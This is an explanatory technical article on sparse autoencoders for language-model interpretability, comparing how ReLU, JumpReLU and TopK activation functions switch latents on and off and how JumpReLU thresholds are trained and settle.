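# How ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK switch sparse autoencoder latents on and off

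## What does a sparse autoencoder's activation function decide?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to interpret a larger one. When a language model processes a token (a word or a fragment of a word), each of its layers produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, so an SAE rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set. Researchers hope that each direction represents something a person can recognise, such as a language, a place or a turn of phrase. The SAE's activation function determines which directions enter the sum. The common choices are ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK. With any of them, a very small change in the activation vector can add a direction to the sum or remove one, but the consequences differ a good deal between the three functions.

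### From activation vector to latents and back

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually has many more directions than the activation vector has dimensions. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic researchers decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 directions. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million directions on activation vectors from GPT-4.

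Why expect so many? The usual answer is the superposition hypothesis, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, take as their motivation. On this hypothesis a model with an n-dimensional activation vector encodes far more than n concepts, each as a fixed direction. So many directions cannot all be at right angles, and they would interfere with one another if many concepts were present at once. The scheme works because only a few are present on any one input. If that is roughly right, then the natural description of an activation vector is the short list of directions present in it. (They add that the method does not stand or fall with the hypothesis, since a faithful and readable decomposition would be useful anyway.)

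Write x for the model's activation vector. The SAE has one hidden layer, and each coordinate of that layer is a latent. Latent i comes with an encoder direction w_i, a bias b_i and a decoder direction d_i. The encoder begins by computing a score for every latent, its pre-activation:

p_i = w_i · (x − b_dec) + b_i

Here b_dec is a fixed vector that the SAE learns in training and that serves as a centre point. The dot product is large when x, measured from that centre, points along w_i, and the bias shifts the score by the same amount on every input. The activation function then turns the pre-activations into activations a_i, none of them negative and most of them zero. The decoder uses these as weights:

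x̂ = b_dec + Σ a_i d_i

The result, x̂, is the SAE's reconstruction of x. Because "activation" has two meanings in this field, "activation vector" below always means x, which comes from the language model, and "activation" alone means a_i, which comes from the SAE. Many papers also call latents "features". *Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents a collection of open SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, notes that earlier work used "feature" for both the SAE's latents and the language model's own features.

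Some SAEs don't subtract b_dec in the encoder. This doesn't affect which latents switch or when, because one can fold the subtraction into the bias and write the pre-activation as a dot product with x plus a constant, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. SAE training often fixes every decoder direction at length 1. Without some such constraint, the SAE could halve all its activations, double the length of all its decoder directions and produce the same reconstructions, so the size of an activation would mean very little.

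Training pushes x̂ towards x, usually by penalising the squared distance between them, and also has to keep the number of active latents low. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, describe these aims as naturally in tension, because for a given training method and number of latents, having fewer active latents typically means a worse reconstruction. A better trade-off between the two does not always mean a better SAE. Gao and colleagues give the limiting case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input, which could reconstruct every vector perfectly by having a latent for each, but would teach people nothing.

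### Which latents, and how strongly

A latent is active on an input when its activation is positive, a definition that Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, state explicitly and that most of the literature shares. The active set is the collection of all latents active on that input, and L0 is how many there are. (Papers often report L0 as an average over many inputs.)

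The activation function therefore determines both whether a latent is active and how strongly. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues drew attention to these two roles because they can interfere with each other. The standard way to train a ReLU SAE adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations, known as the L1 penalty. This penalty is meant to switch latents off, but it also shrinks the activations of latents that should stay on. In the researchers' example, a single latent should have an activation of 1. With a penalty weight of 1, training minimises (1 − a)² + a, which is lowest at a = 1/2, so the latent is correctly active but at half the strength it should have.

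Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, observe that SAEs typically differ in just this step between encoder and decoder. In one line each, the rules are:

- **ReLU:** a_i = p_i if p_i is above zero, otherwise a_i = 0.
- **JumpReLU:** a_i = p_i if p_i is above a positive threshold θ_i, which training sets separately for each latent, otherwise a_i = 0.
- **TopK:** a_i = p_i if p_i is positive and among the k largest pre-activations on that input, otherwise a_i = 0.

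Under all three rules, an active latent keeps its pre-activation as its activation. The rules differ in how they decide which latents are active. ReLU and JumpReLU test each latent's pre-activation on its own, whereas TopK compares it with those of the other latents. Zhang and colleagues call this the difference between absolute and relative activation.

The rules also differ in whether they set a limit on L0, the number of active latents, in advance. With TopK, whoever trains the SAE chooses k, and L0 can never exceed it. With JumpReLU, L0 can vary from token to token, which *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites as an advantage when describing its own SAEs. Inputs do seem to need different numbers of latents. Bussmann and colleagues built a variant of TopK that picks the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can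 have more active latents than others. They found that the number per input ranged from one to more than 80.

Definitions of TopK differ on whether a selected latent must be positive to count as active. Some accounts count all k selected latents; *SplInterp* (2025), a geometric study of SAEs, identifies the TopK set with the k largest entries. Gao and colleagues apply a ReLU after the selection in their code, but remark that it hardly matters because the k largest pre-activations are almost always positive for reasonable choices of k. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that as k grows, the k-th largest score is frequently negative, and the ReLU then sets it to zero. Both reports can be true if Huang and colleagues' larger values of k are outside the range Gao and colleagues considered reasonable. Here, the active set contains only latents with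 a positive activation, so a selected latent is not always active.

This matters because researchers infer meaning from which latents are active. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs distinguish the "space" that astronauts walk in from the "space" between someone's teeth by checking whether the same latent had the largest activation in both sentences. If a slight change in x switches a latent off, an explanation or detector built on that latent fails, even when the text still means the same thing.

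### Boundary, margin, flip and jump

As long as the active set stays the same, an SAE is a very well-behaved object. Call the active set S. Every latent in S has its pre-activation as its activation, so the reconstruction is

x̂ = b_dec + Σ p_i d_i, with the sum running over the latents in S

and each p_i is a linear function of x plus a constant. A small change in x gives a proportionately small change in x̂. *SplInterp* accordingly describes the whole SAE as a patchwork of such pieces, one for each active set. Anything abrupt has to happen at the seams.

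Those seams make up the boundary, which is the set of inputs where an arbitrarily small change can switch some latent on or off. Hindupur and colleagues borrow the term "receptive field" from neuroscience for the region of inputs on which a latent is active, so the boundary also consists of the edges of the latents' receptive fields. A flip is a latent's change from active to inactive, or the reverse, between two versions of an input.

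Any activation function that doesn't give every input the same active set has a boundary where the active set changes abruptly. A straight line between two inputs with different active sets must cross such a boundary, because active sets can't change gradually. For example, there is no set halfway between {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2}.

A latent switches off at an exact point even when its activation changes continuously. If the activation falls smoothly from 0.03 to 0, the latent is active as long as the value is above zero and becomes inactive when it reaches zero.

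A latent can flip on or off without a sudden change in its activation or in the reconstruction. The jump is the amount by which either one still changes when the input change causing the flip is made arbitrarily small. A ReLU latent has no jump because its activation is already close to zero when it switches off. JumpReLU and TopK latents can have one because their activations can drop to zero from well above it. Since each decoder direction has length 1, a jump in one latent's activation moves the reconstruction by the same distance along that latent's direction.

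The last of the four terms, margin, is the distance between a latent's pre-activation and the value at which the latent would switch on or off. That value is zero for ReLU and the threshold for JumpReLU. If a disturbance δ changes x to x + δ, the latent's pre-activation changes by w_i · δ, whose size is at most the length of w_i times the length of δ. Under ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent with margin m therefore cannot flip unless the disturbance is at least as long as m divided by the length of w_i. Under TopK, the switching value is another latent's pre-activation, which also changes with the input, so the bound has to account for both changes.

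The size of a margin depends on the scale of the SAE's encoder. An SAE with longer encoder directions has larger pre-activations and larger margins without being any more stable, so a margin of 0.01 may be tiny in one SAE and ordinary in another. Huang and colleagues count the inputs with margins below 0.01, so they compare these counts within each language model they study, not between models.

The idea predates its use in SAEs and comes from sparse coding, which finds the active latents by solving an optimisation problem for each input instead of computing them in one pass with an encoder layer. *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding* (2012) proved that if enough inactive latents are far enough from becoming active, a small change to the set of directions leaves them inactive. In *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020) used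 the same quantity, under the name "encoder gap", for small changes to the input. The encoder gap covers only inactive latents, while the margin also covers active ones.

### Four latents and a small disturbance

A made-up example with four latents is enough to show the rules diverging. On some input the pre-activations are

(0.90, 0.52, 0.50, 0.03)

and a small disturbance of the input turns them into

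(0.90, 0.49, 0.51, −0.01).

Each score changes by at most 0.04, and the vector of changes is about 4% as long as the original score vector. For simplicity, every JumpReLU latent has the same threshold, 0.495, and TopK keeps k = 2 latents.

| Rule | Activations before | Activations after | Active set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (0.90, 0.52, 0.50, 0.03) | (0.90, 0.49, 0.51, 0) | {1, 2, 3, 4} → {1, 2, 3} |
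| JumpReLU, threshold 0.495 | (0.90, 0.52, 0.50, 0) | (0.90, 0, 0.51, 0) | {1, 2, 3} → {1, 3} |
| TopK, k = 2 | (0.90, 0.52, 0, 0) | (0.90, 0, 0.51, 0) | {1, 2} → {1, 3} |

Latent 1 has a wide margin under all three rules, 0.90 under ReLU and about 0.40 under JumpReLU and TopK. The remaining latents show that a latent can be safe under one rule and easily flipped under another. Latent 2 has a margin of 0.52 under ReLU but only 0.025 under JumpReLU, so the disturbance, which lowers its score by 0.03, switches it off there. Latent 4 flips under ReLU but not under JumpReLU or TopK, where it was already inactive.

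A latent with a small margin does not always flip, either. Under JumpReLU, latent 3 has the smallest margin of all, 0.005, but it stays on because the disturbance raises its score.

The changes in activation are also uneven in size. When latent 4 switches off under ReLU, its activation falls by 0.03. ReLU is continuous, so the change at the moment of switching can be arbitrarily small. When latent 2 switches off under JumpReLU, its activation falls by 0.52. The first 0.025 is a continuous fall to the threshold, and the remaining 0.495 is a jump to zero that happens however slightly the latent crosses the threshold. TopK produces two flips where the other rules produce one, because latent 3 switches on when latent 2 switches off.

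## Where does a ReLU latent switch, and what does its bias do?

A ReLU latent is active when its pre-activation p_i is above zero, so it switches where p_i = 0. Setting the formula for p_i to zero gives

w_i · (x − b_dec) = −b_i

The inputs x that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, the many-dimensional equivalent of a flat sheet, perpendicular to the encoder direction w_i. The hyperplane has no edges or bends because ReLU acts on each latent separately. The boundary of the whole SAE consists of all these hyperplanes, one per latent.

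Moving x a distance t straight along w_i changes p_i by t‖w_i‖, where ‖w_i‖ is the length of w_i, so the distance from x to the hyperplane is |p_i| / ‖w_i‖. Moving in any other direction changes p_i less over the same distance, and moving at right angles to w_i doesn't change it at all. In a space of 512 dimensions, a random direction typically has only about 4% of its length along w_i. A random disturbance would therefore usually have to be more than 20 times as long as one pointing straight at the boundary to reach it.

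The bias b_i sets how far the hyperplane lies from the centre b_dec. This distance is −b_i / ‖w_i‖, measured in the direction of w_i. If w_i has length 1, a bias of −0.2 puts the boundary 0.2 from the centre and a bias of −0.5 puts it 0.5 away. A more negative bias moves the boundary outward, so fewer inputs lie beyond it.

When inputs have many dimensions, a small bias can greatly change how often a latent is active. Suppose every input lay at distance 1 from the centre, in a random direction in 512 dimensions. A latent with an encoder direction of length 1 and no bias would be active on half of the inputs. With a bias of −0.1 it would be active on about 1%, and with a bias of −0.2 on a few in a million. Real activation vectors are not scattered at random, so these figures are only illustrative.

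### Why training favours a negative bias

The directions in an SAE overlap, so a latent's score can be positive even when the feature it stands for is absent. Take the simple case in which each latent's encoder direction equals its decoder direction and has length 1 ("tied" weights). Let the input be b_dec plus a sum of features, with feature j present at strength g_j along d_j. Then

p_i = g_i + Σ (d_i · d_j) g_j + b_i, with the sum running over all j other than i

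The sum in the middle is cross-talk, the contribution of other features to latent i's score. If three other features each have strength 1 and an overlap of 0.1 with d_i, the cross-talk is 0.3. Without a bias, latent i would activate at 0.3 on an input that doesn't contain its feature. A bias of −0.3 cancels the cross-talk and keeps the latent off.

Wright and Sharkey's *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (2024) gives fairly direct evidence that biases affect how many latents switch on in practice. They trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on every layer of Pythia-70m, a small language model, then removed the penalty and retrained only selected parts. In one version, they retrained just the encoder biases and a factor that rescales each latent's activation, and the number of active latents rose sharply. Rescaling an activation of zero leaves it at zero, so the change in biases must have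 caused the rise.

The tendency towards negative biases predates SAEs for language models. Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014), in *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features*, found that hidden biases became large and negative across a range of regularised autoencoders, including ones trained on small image patches. They attributed this to each hidden unit both selecting whether its weight vector is used in the reconstruction and supplying the coefficient. The evidence that biases are negative in modern SAEs is weaker. Taggart, who designed the ProLU activation function, guessed from histograms saved during training that 80–99% of the biases were negative, and expected the share to vary with the weight of the L1 penalty.

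Cross-talk also inflates the scores of latents whose features are present. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, derived the bias that would correct for this in an SAE with tied weights. It equals minus the average cross-talk on the inputs where the latent is active, if the activations are the best possible ones for the active set. In SAEs they trained on Pythia-160M, the learned biases matched this prediction closely under TopK and BatchTopK, and less closely under JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which nests smaller SAEs inside a larger one).

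The experiments didn't include plain ReLU SAEs. The SAEs tested have another way to switch latents off, which leaves the bias freer to correct magnitudes. In a plain ReLU SAE, the bias must do both. To keep a latent off reliably, it must offset nearly the largest cross-talk that occurs when the feature is absent, but to correct an active latent, it should offset only the average cross-talk when the feature is present. A bias low enough to keep latents off will often subtract too much from the active ones.

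Most SAEs don't tie their encoder and decoder weights, so the encoder can also reduce cross-talk by turning its directions away from other latents' decoder directions. Costa and Tolooshams found that it does so for pairs of latents that are often strongly active together. This can't remove all the cross-talk, because an encoder direction can't be at right angles to thousands of decoder directions that together span the space.

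### The price is shrinkage

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues use a toy model to illustrate a drawback of filtering. A latent's score is high when its feature is present, and low but not always negative when the feature is absent. A plain ReLU keeps the small positive scores as false positives. Lowering the bias removes them, but it also reduces every score that stays positive, so the SAE systematically underestimates how strongly features are present, an error called shrinkage.

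Some made-up numbers show how unevenly the cost falls. Suppose that the scores on inputs without the feature reach 0.3, and that otherwise the score equals the feature's true strength. The researcher lowers the bias from 0 to −0.3:

| Input | Activation with bias 0 | Activation with bias −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature absent, cross-talk 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Feature present at strength 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
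| Feature present at strength 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Feature present at strength 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The strongest instance loses 30% of its activation and the middle one loses 60%, while the weakest disappears.

Scaling the activations back up can't undo the bias's subtraction at every feature strength. Dividing the encoder direction and the bias by 0.7 restores the activation at strength 1 and leaves the boundary where it was, since the boundary depends only on their ratio. But the activation is then 0.29 at strength 0.5 and 2.43 at strength 2. Taggart (2024), in *ProLU*, makes the general point that a latent with a nonzero encoder bias reconstructs its feature's magnitude exactly at only one strength.

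The L1 penalty produces shrinkage even where there is no cross-talk, as in the earlier example where it halves an activation of 1. In general, for a single feature of strength g and a penalty of weight c, training minimises

(g − a)² + c·a

which is smallest at a = g − c/2, or at zero if g is below c/2. Wright and Sharkey derive this result and point out that the loss is a constant amount, whatever the feature's strength. The optimum is therefore exactly what a ReLU latent computes when its bias is −c/2. In this simple case the penalty and the interference filter call for the same thing, a lower bias, though for different reasons.

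Wright and Sharkey then checked their Pythia-70m SAEs for shrinkage by comparing the lengths of reconstructions and inputs. Reconstructions were on average 84–89% as long as the inputs in five of the six layers, and over 99% as long in the last layer. According to the toy formula, shrinkage should not depend on how often a feature occurs, but the amount by which latents grew after retraining without the penalty was strongly correlated with frequency.

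Comparing the lengths of reconstructions and inputs also overstates the shrinkage somewhat. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of their paper on Gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues show that an imperfect SAE with no shrinkage still produces reconstructions that are shorter than its inputs on average, because part of each input is missing. They therefore use a different measure, γ, the average squared length of x̂ divided by the average of x̂ · x. It is 1 when rescaling the reconstructions would not improve them and below 1 when they are too small. For standard ReLU SAEs on a one-layer language model, γ was below 1 and fell further as the penalty grew, so the shrinkage is real.

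Researchers still treat it as a standard fault of this kind of training. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose reducing it with an L1 penalty that is lighter for latents with a high average activation and heavier for latents that are rarely active.

### A flip without a jump

The bias affects a latent's magnitude but leaves ReLU continuous. Latent i contributes a_i d_i to the reconstruction, and a_i is zero at the boundary, so the reconstruction does not jump when the latent switches on or off. The slope does change abruptly there. A small movement δ in the input changes the latent's contribution by (w_i · δ) d_i on the active side and has no effect on it on the inactive side.

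A ReLU encoder's output is continuous whatever its weights are. Chaudhry and colleagues describe L1 sparse coding as unstable and even discontinuous, but they mean the ideal activations that a full optimisation would find for each input, which can become very sensitive when directions overlap heavily. A ReLU encoder only approximates those activations in one pass.

Switching a ReLU latent off can change the reconstruction very little. In the running example, latent 4 switches off when its activation falls from 0.03 to zero, which moves the reconstruction by 0.03 along d_4. Latent 2 stays active as its activation falls from 0.52 to 0.49, and this moves the reconstruction by the same distance along d_2.

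The active set changes much more than the activations do, so how much the SAE's description appears to change depends on which of the two is compared. L0 falls from 4 to 3, and the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of latents in both active sets divided by the number in either, is 3/4. The cosine similarity between the two lists of activations, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction, is above 0.999.

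Whether a flip like latent 4's matters depends on how people use the latents. Anyone who feeds the reconstruction back into the language model can ignore it. It matters to someone who counts active latents, measures the overlap of active sets, or builds a detector that treats any activation above zero as a sign that the feature is present. Such a detector gives a latent at 0.03 the same weight as one at 0.90. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues suspected this sort of problem in one of their own comparisons, noting that L0 is quite sensitive to noise and that standard SAEs tend to have a fair number of latents with very low activations. A later section covers how to measure the number of latents close enough to zero to flip.

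Ignoring all activations below a cutoff, such as 0.1, helps only if fewer latents lie near the cutoff than near zero. With a cutoff of 0.1, latent 4 would count as absent both before and after the disturbance, so its flip would no longer matter. But a small disturbance could then change whether latents near 0.1 count as present.

### Separating detection from magnitude

Since shrinkage comes from using one score both to detect a feature and to measure it, an obvious remedy is to use two. The Gated SAE does this. For each latent it computes a gate score and a magnitude score:

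gate_i = w_i · (x − b_dec) + b_i^gate

mag_i = s_i w_i · (x − b_dec) + b_i^mag

The latent is active only if both scores are positive, and its activation is then mag_i. The two scores share an encoder direction but have separate biases, and the positive factor s_i lets them differ in scale. In the table's example, a gate bias of −0.3 with a magnitude bias of 0 and s_i = 1 would keep the latent off at a cross-talk of 0.3 and still give the correct activation at feature strengths of 0.5 and 1. The latent would still be off at a feature strength of 0.25.

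Training applies the L1 penalty only to the positive gate scores, so the penalty no longer directly shrinks the magnitudes. But the gate's on/off step passes no gradient back to the gate's parameters, so the penalty alone would push the gate scores down. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues therefore add a second reconstruction task, which uses the positive gate scores as activations for a frozen copy of the decoder. This task adds 50% to the computation in each training update.

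The resulting SAEs had a γ of about 1, and at many of the places tested in the language models, they needed about half as many active latents as standard SAEs for a comparable reconstruction. Removing shrinkage accounts for only a small part of that gain. When the researchers froze a standard SAE's encoder and decoder directions and trained only a rescaling and a shift of the magnitudes, the shrinkage went away but most of the gap to the Gated SAE remained. They concluded that Gated SAEs also learn better directions. This suggests that using one score both to switch a latent on and to set its magnitude distorts what an SAE learns as well as the size of its activations.

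Because the two scores share a direction, one can rewrite the gate as a threshold on the magnitude score. The gate opens when mag_i exceeds

θ_i = b_i^mag − s_i b_i^gate

which is 0.3 in the example. With a positive θ_i this is the JumpReLU rule, whose own training method also avoids the L1 penalty. The gain in accuracy comes at the expense of ReLU's continuity: as the score falls past 0.3, the activation drops from 0.3 to zero at once.

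## How does a JumpReLU threshold create a jump, and what sets the threshold?

In a single formula, the JumpReLU rule for a latent with threshold θ_i is

a_i = p_i · 1[p_i > θ_i]

The factor in brackets is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. As p_i falls, the activation falls with it as far as θ_i and then drops straight to zero. Crossing the threshold therefore changes the activation by θ_i. Since latent i contributes a_i d_i to the reconstruction, it also moves the reconstruction by θ_i‖d_i‖. Neither amount depends on how small the change in the input was. (The function is older than its use in SAEs, and got its name in work on defending networks against adversarial attacks.)

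In the running example, the disturbance that switches latent 2 off moves the reconstruction 0.52 along d_2, about 17 times as far as under ReLU. The jump accounts for 0.495 of that 0.52. In a ReLU SAE, the reconstruction can move at most a fixed constant times the length of the disturbance. A JumpReLU SAE has no such constant, because close to a threshold the ratio of the reconstruction's movement to the disturbance's length grows without limit.

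### Two lines instead of one

The boundary of a JumpReLU latent is still a hyperplane perpendicular to w_i, now at

w_i · (x − b_dec) = θ_i − b_i

The position of the boundary where a latent switches on depends only on the difference between the threshold and the bias, but the size of the jump depends on the threshold. If the threshold and bias both rise by 0.1, the boundary stays where it is, while the jump and every positive activation grow by 0.1.

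In their paper on Gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe the jump geometrically. A ReLU latent has one line, which determines both where the latent switches on and where its activation is measured from. A JumpReLU latent has two lines, because it switches on at p_i = θ_i but its activation is measured from p_i = 0. The lines are θ_i/‖w_i‖ apart, and the jump is the increase in p_i between them, which is θ_i. This gap lets the latent stay off when p_i is low without shrinking its activation when it is on, as a lower bias would. If θ_i were zero, the two lines would coincide and the latent would be a ReLU latent with no jump.

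The gap seems useful. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared SAEs with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. At the same L0, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activation vectors more faithfully than Gated SAEs and at least as faithfully as TopK SAEs. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* still uses JumpReLU as its main method for SAEs on the Qwen3 models.

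Like the size of an activation, the jump size θ_i is hard to compare between SAEs unless ‖d_i‖ is fixed and the inputs are on the same scale. *Gemma Scope* reports that the lengths of raw activation vectors can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. The researchers therefore train the SAEs on inputs scaled to a mean squared length of 1, then rescale the parameters so that the SAEs can take raw vectors. If the decoder directions keep length 1, this rescaling multiplies each threshold by the same factor as the inputs, so a larger threshold in one layer may only reflect longer activation vectors there.

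### Why the threshold has no ordinary gradient

Researchers train SAEs by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would respond to a slight change in each parameter and then adjusts the parameter to lower the loss. In *Jumping Ahead* the loss for one input is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · L0

The second term adds λ to the loss for each active latent, however large its activation, so it doesn't shrink activations the way an L1 penalty does.

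On a single input, though, the loss changes only when a threshold crosses its latent's score. Latent 2's score is 0.52, so raising its threshold from 0.495 to 0.51 changes neither the reconstruction nor L0, but raising it to 0.53 changes both. The derivative of the loss with respect to this threshold is zero everywhere except at 0.52, where it doesn't exist, so ordinary gradient descent would never move the threshold.

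Rajamanoharan and colleagues get round this with a straight-through estimator. The SAE computes its activations with the true jump, but when training works backwards through the network to find the gradients, it substitutes an artificial slope. In effect, the slope spreads the jump over a window of width ε centred on the threshold. For an input whose score is within ε/2 of θ_i, the substitutes are

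∂a_i/∂θ_i = −θ_i/ε and ∂L0/∂θ_i = −1/ε

and for any other input both are zero. They are negative because raising the threshold switches the latent off. With ε = 0.001, latent 2's window runs from 0.4945 to 0.4955, so an input on which it scores 0.52 has no influence on its threshold.

The artificial slope applies only to thresholds. In the researchers' code, the L0 penalty sends no gradient to the pre-activations, so the encoder and decoder learn only from the reconstruction error, while the thresholds control sparsity. When a latent narrowly misses its threshold on an input, that input can change the threshold but not the latent's encoder direction.

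### What the window estimates

The artificial slope is justified because the average loss over many inputs has a useful slope, even though the loss on a single input does not.

Suppose θ_i rises by a tiny amount h. This affects only inputs with a score between θ_i and θ_i + h, which make up a fraction ρ_i(θ_i)·h of the total. Here ρ_i is the probability density of latent i's pre-activation, or how thickly the scores cluster around a value. On each of these inputs the latent switches off. The squared error rises by B_i, the reduction that the latent was providing, and the penalty falls by λ. The gradient of the average loss is therefore

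∂E[loss]/∂θ_i = ρ_i(θ_i) · (E[B_i | p_i = θ_i] − λ)

where the expectation on the right is an average over inputs exactly at the boundary. If the latent earns more than its price there, the gradient is positive and training lowers the threshold. If it earns less, training raises it.

To find B_i, write r_i for what remains of x after subtracting b_dec and the contributions of all the other active latents. The squared error is ‖r_i‖² without latent i and ‖r_i − θ_i d_i‖² with it, so

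B_i = 2θ_i d_i · r_i − θ_i²‖d_i‖²

This is the expected gradient that Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive, with two differences in notation. They write p_i for the density, which is ρ_i here, and π_i for the pre-activation. Their main formula also has a shorter expression in place of B_i:

I_i = 2θ_i d_i · (x − x̂)

I_i equals the true benefit B_i only under a particular convention, because it is unclear whether x̂ includes latent i when the latent is exactly at its threshold. For example, if the latent has a decoder direction of length 1 and a threshold of 0.2, and 0.2 is exactly the right activation for the input, then B_i is 0.04. But I_i is 0.08 if x̂ leaves the latent out and zero if x̂ includes it. The researchers therefore set the step function to one half at the threshold, so that x̂ includes half of the latent and I_i is 0.04.

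Training gives nearly the same result without the convention. If the window is narrow, about half the inputs in it lie above the threshold and half below, so the values that are too low roughly cancel those that are too high.

When a latent is useful, the squared error and the penalty contribute to the gradient with opposite signs. The squared error falls as the latent's activation rises, so its derivative with respect to the activation is negative. Multiplying that derivative by the negative slope −θ_i/ε gives a positive contribution, while the penalty's contribution stays negative.

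For a batch of N inputs, the gradient from the straight-through estimator is

(1/Nε) Σ (I_i − λ), with the sum running over the inputs in the window

This is a kernel density estimate, a refinement of the histogram. A histogram estimates a density by dividing the number of observations in a bin by the total number of observations and by the bin's width. Here the bin is the window of width ε centred on the threshold. The number of inputs in the window divided by Nε estimates ρ_i(θ_i), and the average of I_i − λ over those inputs estimates the bracketed expression in the expected gradient.

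The window's width, ε, matters, as bin width does in a histogram. *Jumping Ahead* uses batches of 4,096 inputs and ε = 0.001. If a latent's density at its threshold is 1, about four inputs per batch fall in the window. If the density is 0.01, about one input falls in it every 24 batches. *Gemma Scope* reports that when ε is too small, the estimates are so noisy that the thresholds fail to train and the SAE never becomes sparse. It also reports that when ε is too large, the estimates are steadier but biased, so the SAE is sparse but reconstructs less well than it could. The window's shape matters much less, since Rajamanoharan and colleagues got similar results with triangular, Gaussian and other kernels.

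A good value of ε also depends on the scale of the data. *Gemma Scope* and *Jumping Ahead* both set ε and every starting threshold to 0.001, with inputs scaled to a mean squared length of 1. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) follows the same procedure but sets both values to 1.0, which it tuned for artificial data.

### Where the threshold settles

With the other parameters held fixed, the threshold stops moving when the expected gradient is zero. Either

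E[B_i | p_i = θ_i] = λ

or ρ_i(θ_i) = 0. In the first case, keeping the latent on and switching it off cost the same on average for inputs at the boundary. In the second, there are no inputs at the boundary.

The first condition has a simple solution for a single isolated latent. Suppose that no other latent overlaps with it, its decoder direction has length 1, and its pre-activation equals the true strength of its feature. At the boundary, d_i · r_i is then θ_i, so B_i = 2θ_i² − θ_i² = θ_i², and the threshold settles at

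θ_i = √λ

A sparsity penalty of 0.04 per active latent gives a threshold of 0.2. If the threshold is lower than 0.2, a latent with an activation just above it reduces the squared error by less than 0.04, so training raises the threshold. If the threshold is higher than 0.2, training lowers it, because a latent with an activation just below it would reduce the error by more than 0.04. The threshold of 0.495 in the running example would need a penalty of about 0.245.

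The same cutoff appears in classical sparse coding, where minimising squared error plus a penalty for each nonzero coefficient leads to hard thresholding. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (2023) describes a version that repeatedly sets to zero every coefficient whose size is at most the square root of a parameter corresponding to λ.

If all latents were isolated and calibrated, they would all have the same threshold, since they all face the same λ. Real latents overlap, and some inputs reach the boundary through cross-talk alone. Suppose that a share q of the inputs at the boundary contain the feature at strength θ_i, while the rest don't contain it and have nothing for the latent to explain. Keeping the latent on reduces the squared error by θ_i² in the first group and increases it by θ_i² in the second. The condition becomes

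(2q − 1)θ_i² = λ

With q = 3/4 and λ = 0.04, the threshold is about 0.28 instead of 0.2. If no more than half of the inputs at the boundary contain the feature, no positive value of λ satisfies the equation, and training keeps raising the threshold. The share q normally changes with the score, so each latent's threshold depends on how its own true and false detections are distributed.

The penalty for an extra active latent need not be constant either. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained SAEs towards a chosen L0 by replacing the penalty with λ(L0/L0_target − 1)². An extra latent then raises the penalty on inputs that already have at least the target number of active latents and lowers it on inputs that have fewer. The threshold settles where the average benefit of an extra latent equals the average of these changes in the penalty.

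Training may not reach the balance point. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports experiments that used this kind of penalty and added noise to the pre-activations during training. The target L0 was 256, but the final L0 was 122 and 203 at the two highest noise levels. The paper attributes this to the noise pushing pre-activations below the thresholds faster than the penalty could lower the thresholds. At one lower noise level, L0 ended up 30% above the target.

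### Indifference does not keep inputs away

At the balance point, the loss is equal on both sides of the boundary, but the reconstruction can differ a good deal. In the isolated case with λ = 0.04, switching the latent off at the threshold raises the squared error by 0.04 and lowers the penalty by 0.04. The total loss stays the same, but the reconstruction moves by 0.2, which is about a fifth of the length of a typical input when inputs have a mean squared length of 1.

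The indifference may also hold only on average. In the example with q = 3/4, switching the latent off raises the loss by 0.04 for each input that contains the feature and lowers it by 0.12 for each that doesn't. These effects cancel because three times as many inputs contain the feature as lack it. A threshold on a single score cannot treat the two groups differently.

The loss also doesn't directly reward a threshold for having few inputs near it. The density ρ_i(θ_i) multiplies the whole gradient, so it affects how fast the threshold moves but not which way. If twice as many inputs had scores around 0.2 in the isolated case, the gradient would be twice as large on both sides of 0.2 but still zero at 0.2, so the threshold would still settle there.

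A threshold can still end up in a region where few inputs fall. If inputs with the feature score much higher than inputs without it, the benefit of keeping the latent on changes from negative to positive somewhere between the two groups, and the threshold will tend to settle there. This depends on the encoder having separated the groups, and training does not push the threshold toward the middle of the gap, where the margins would be widest.

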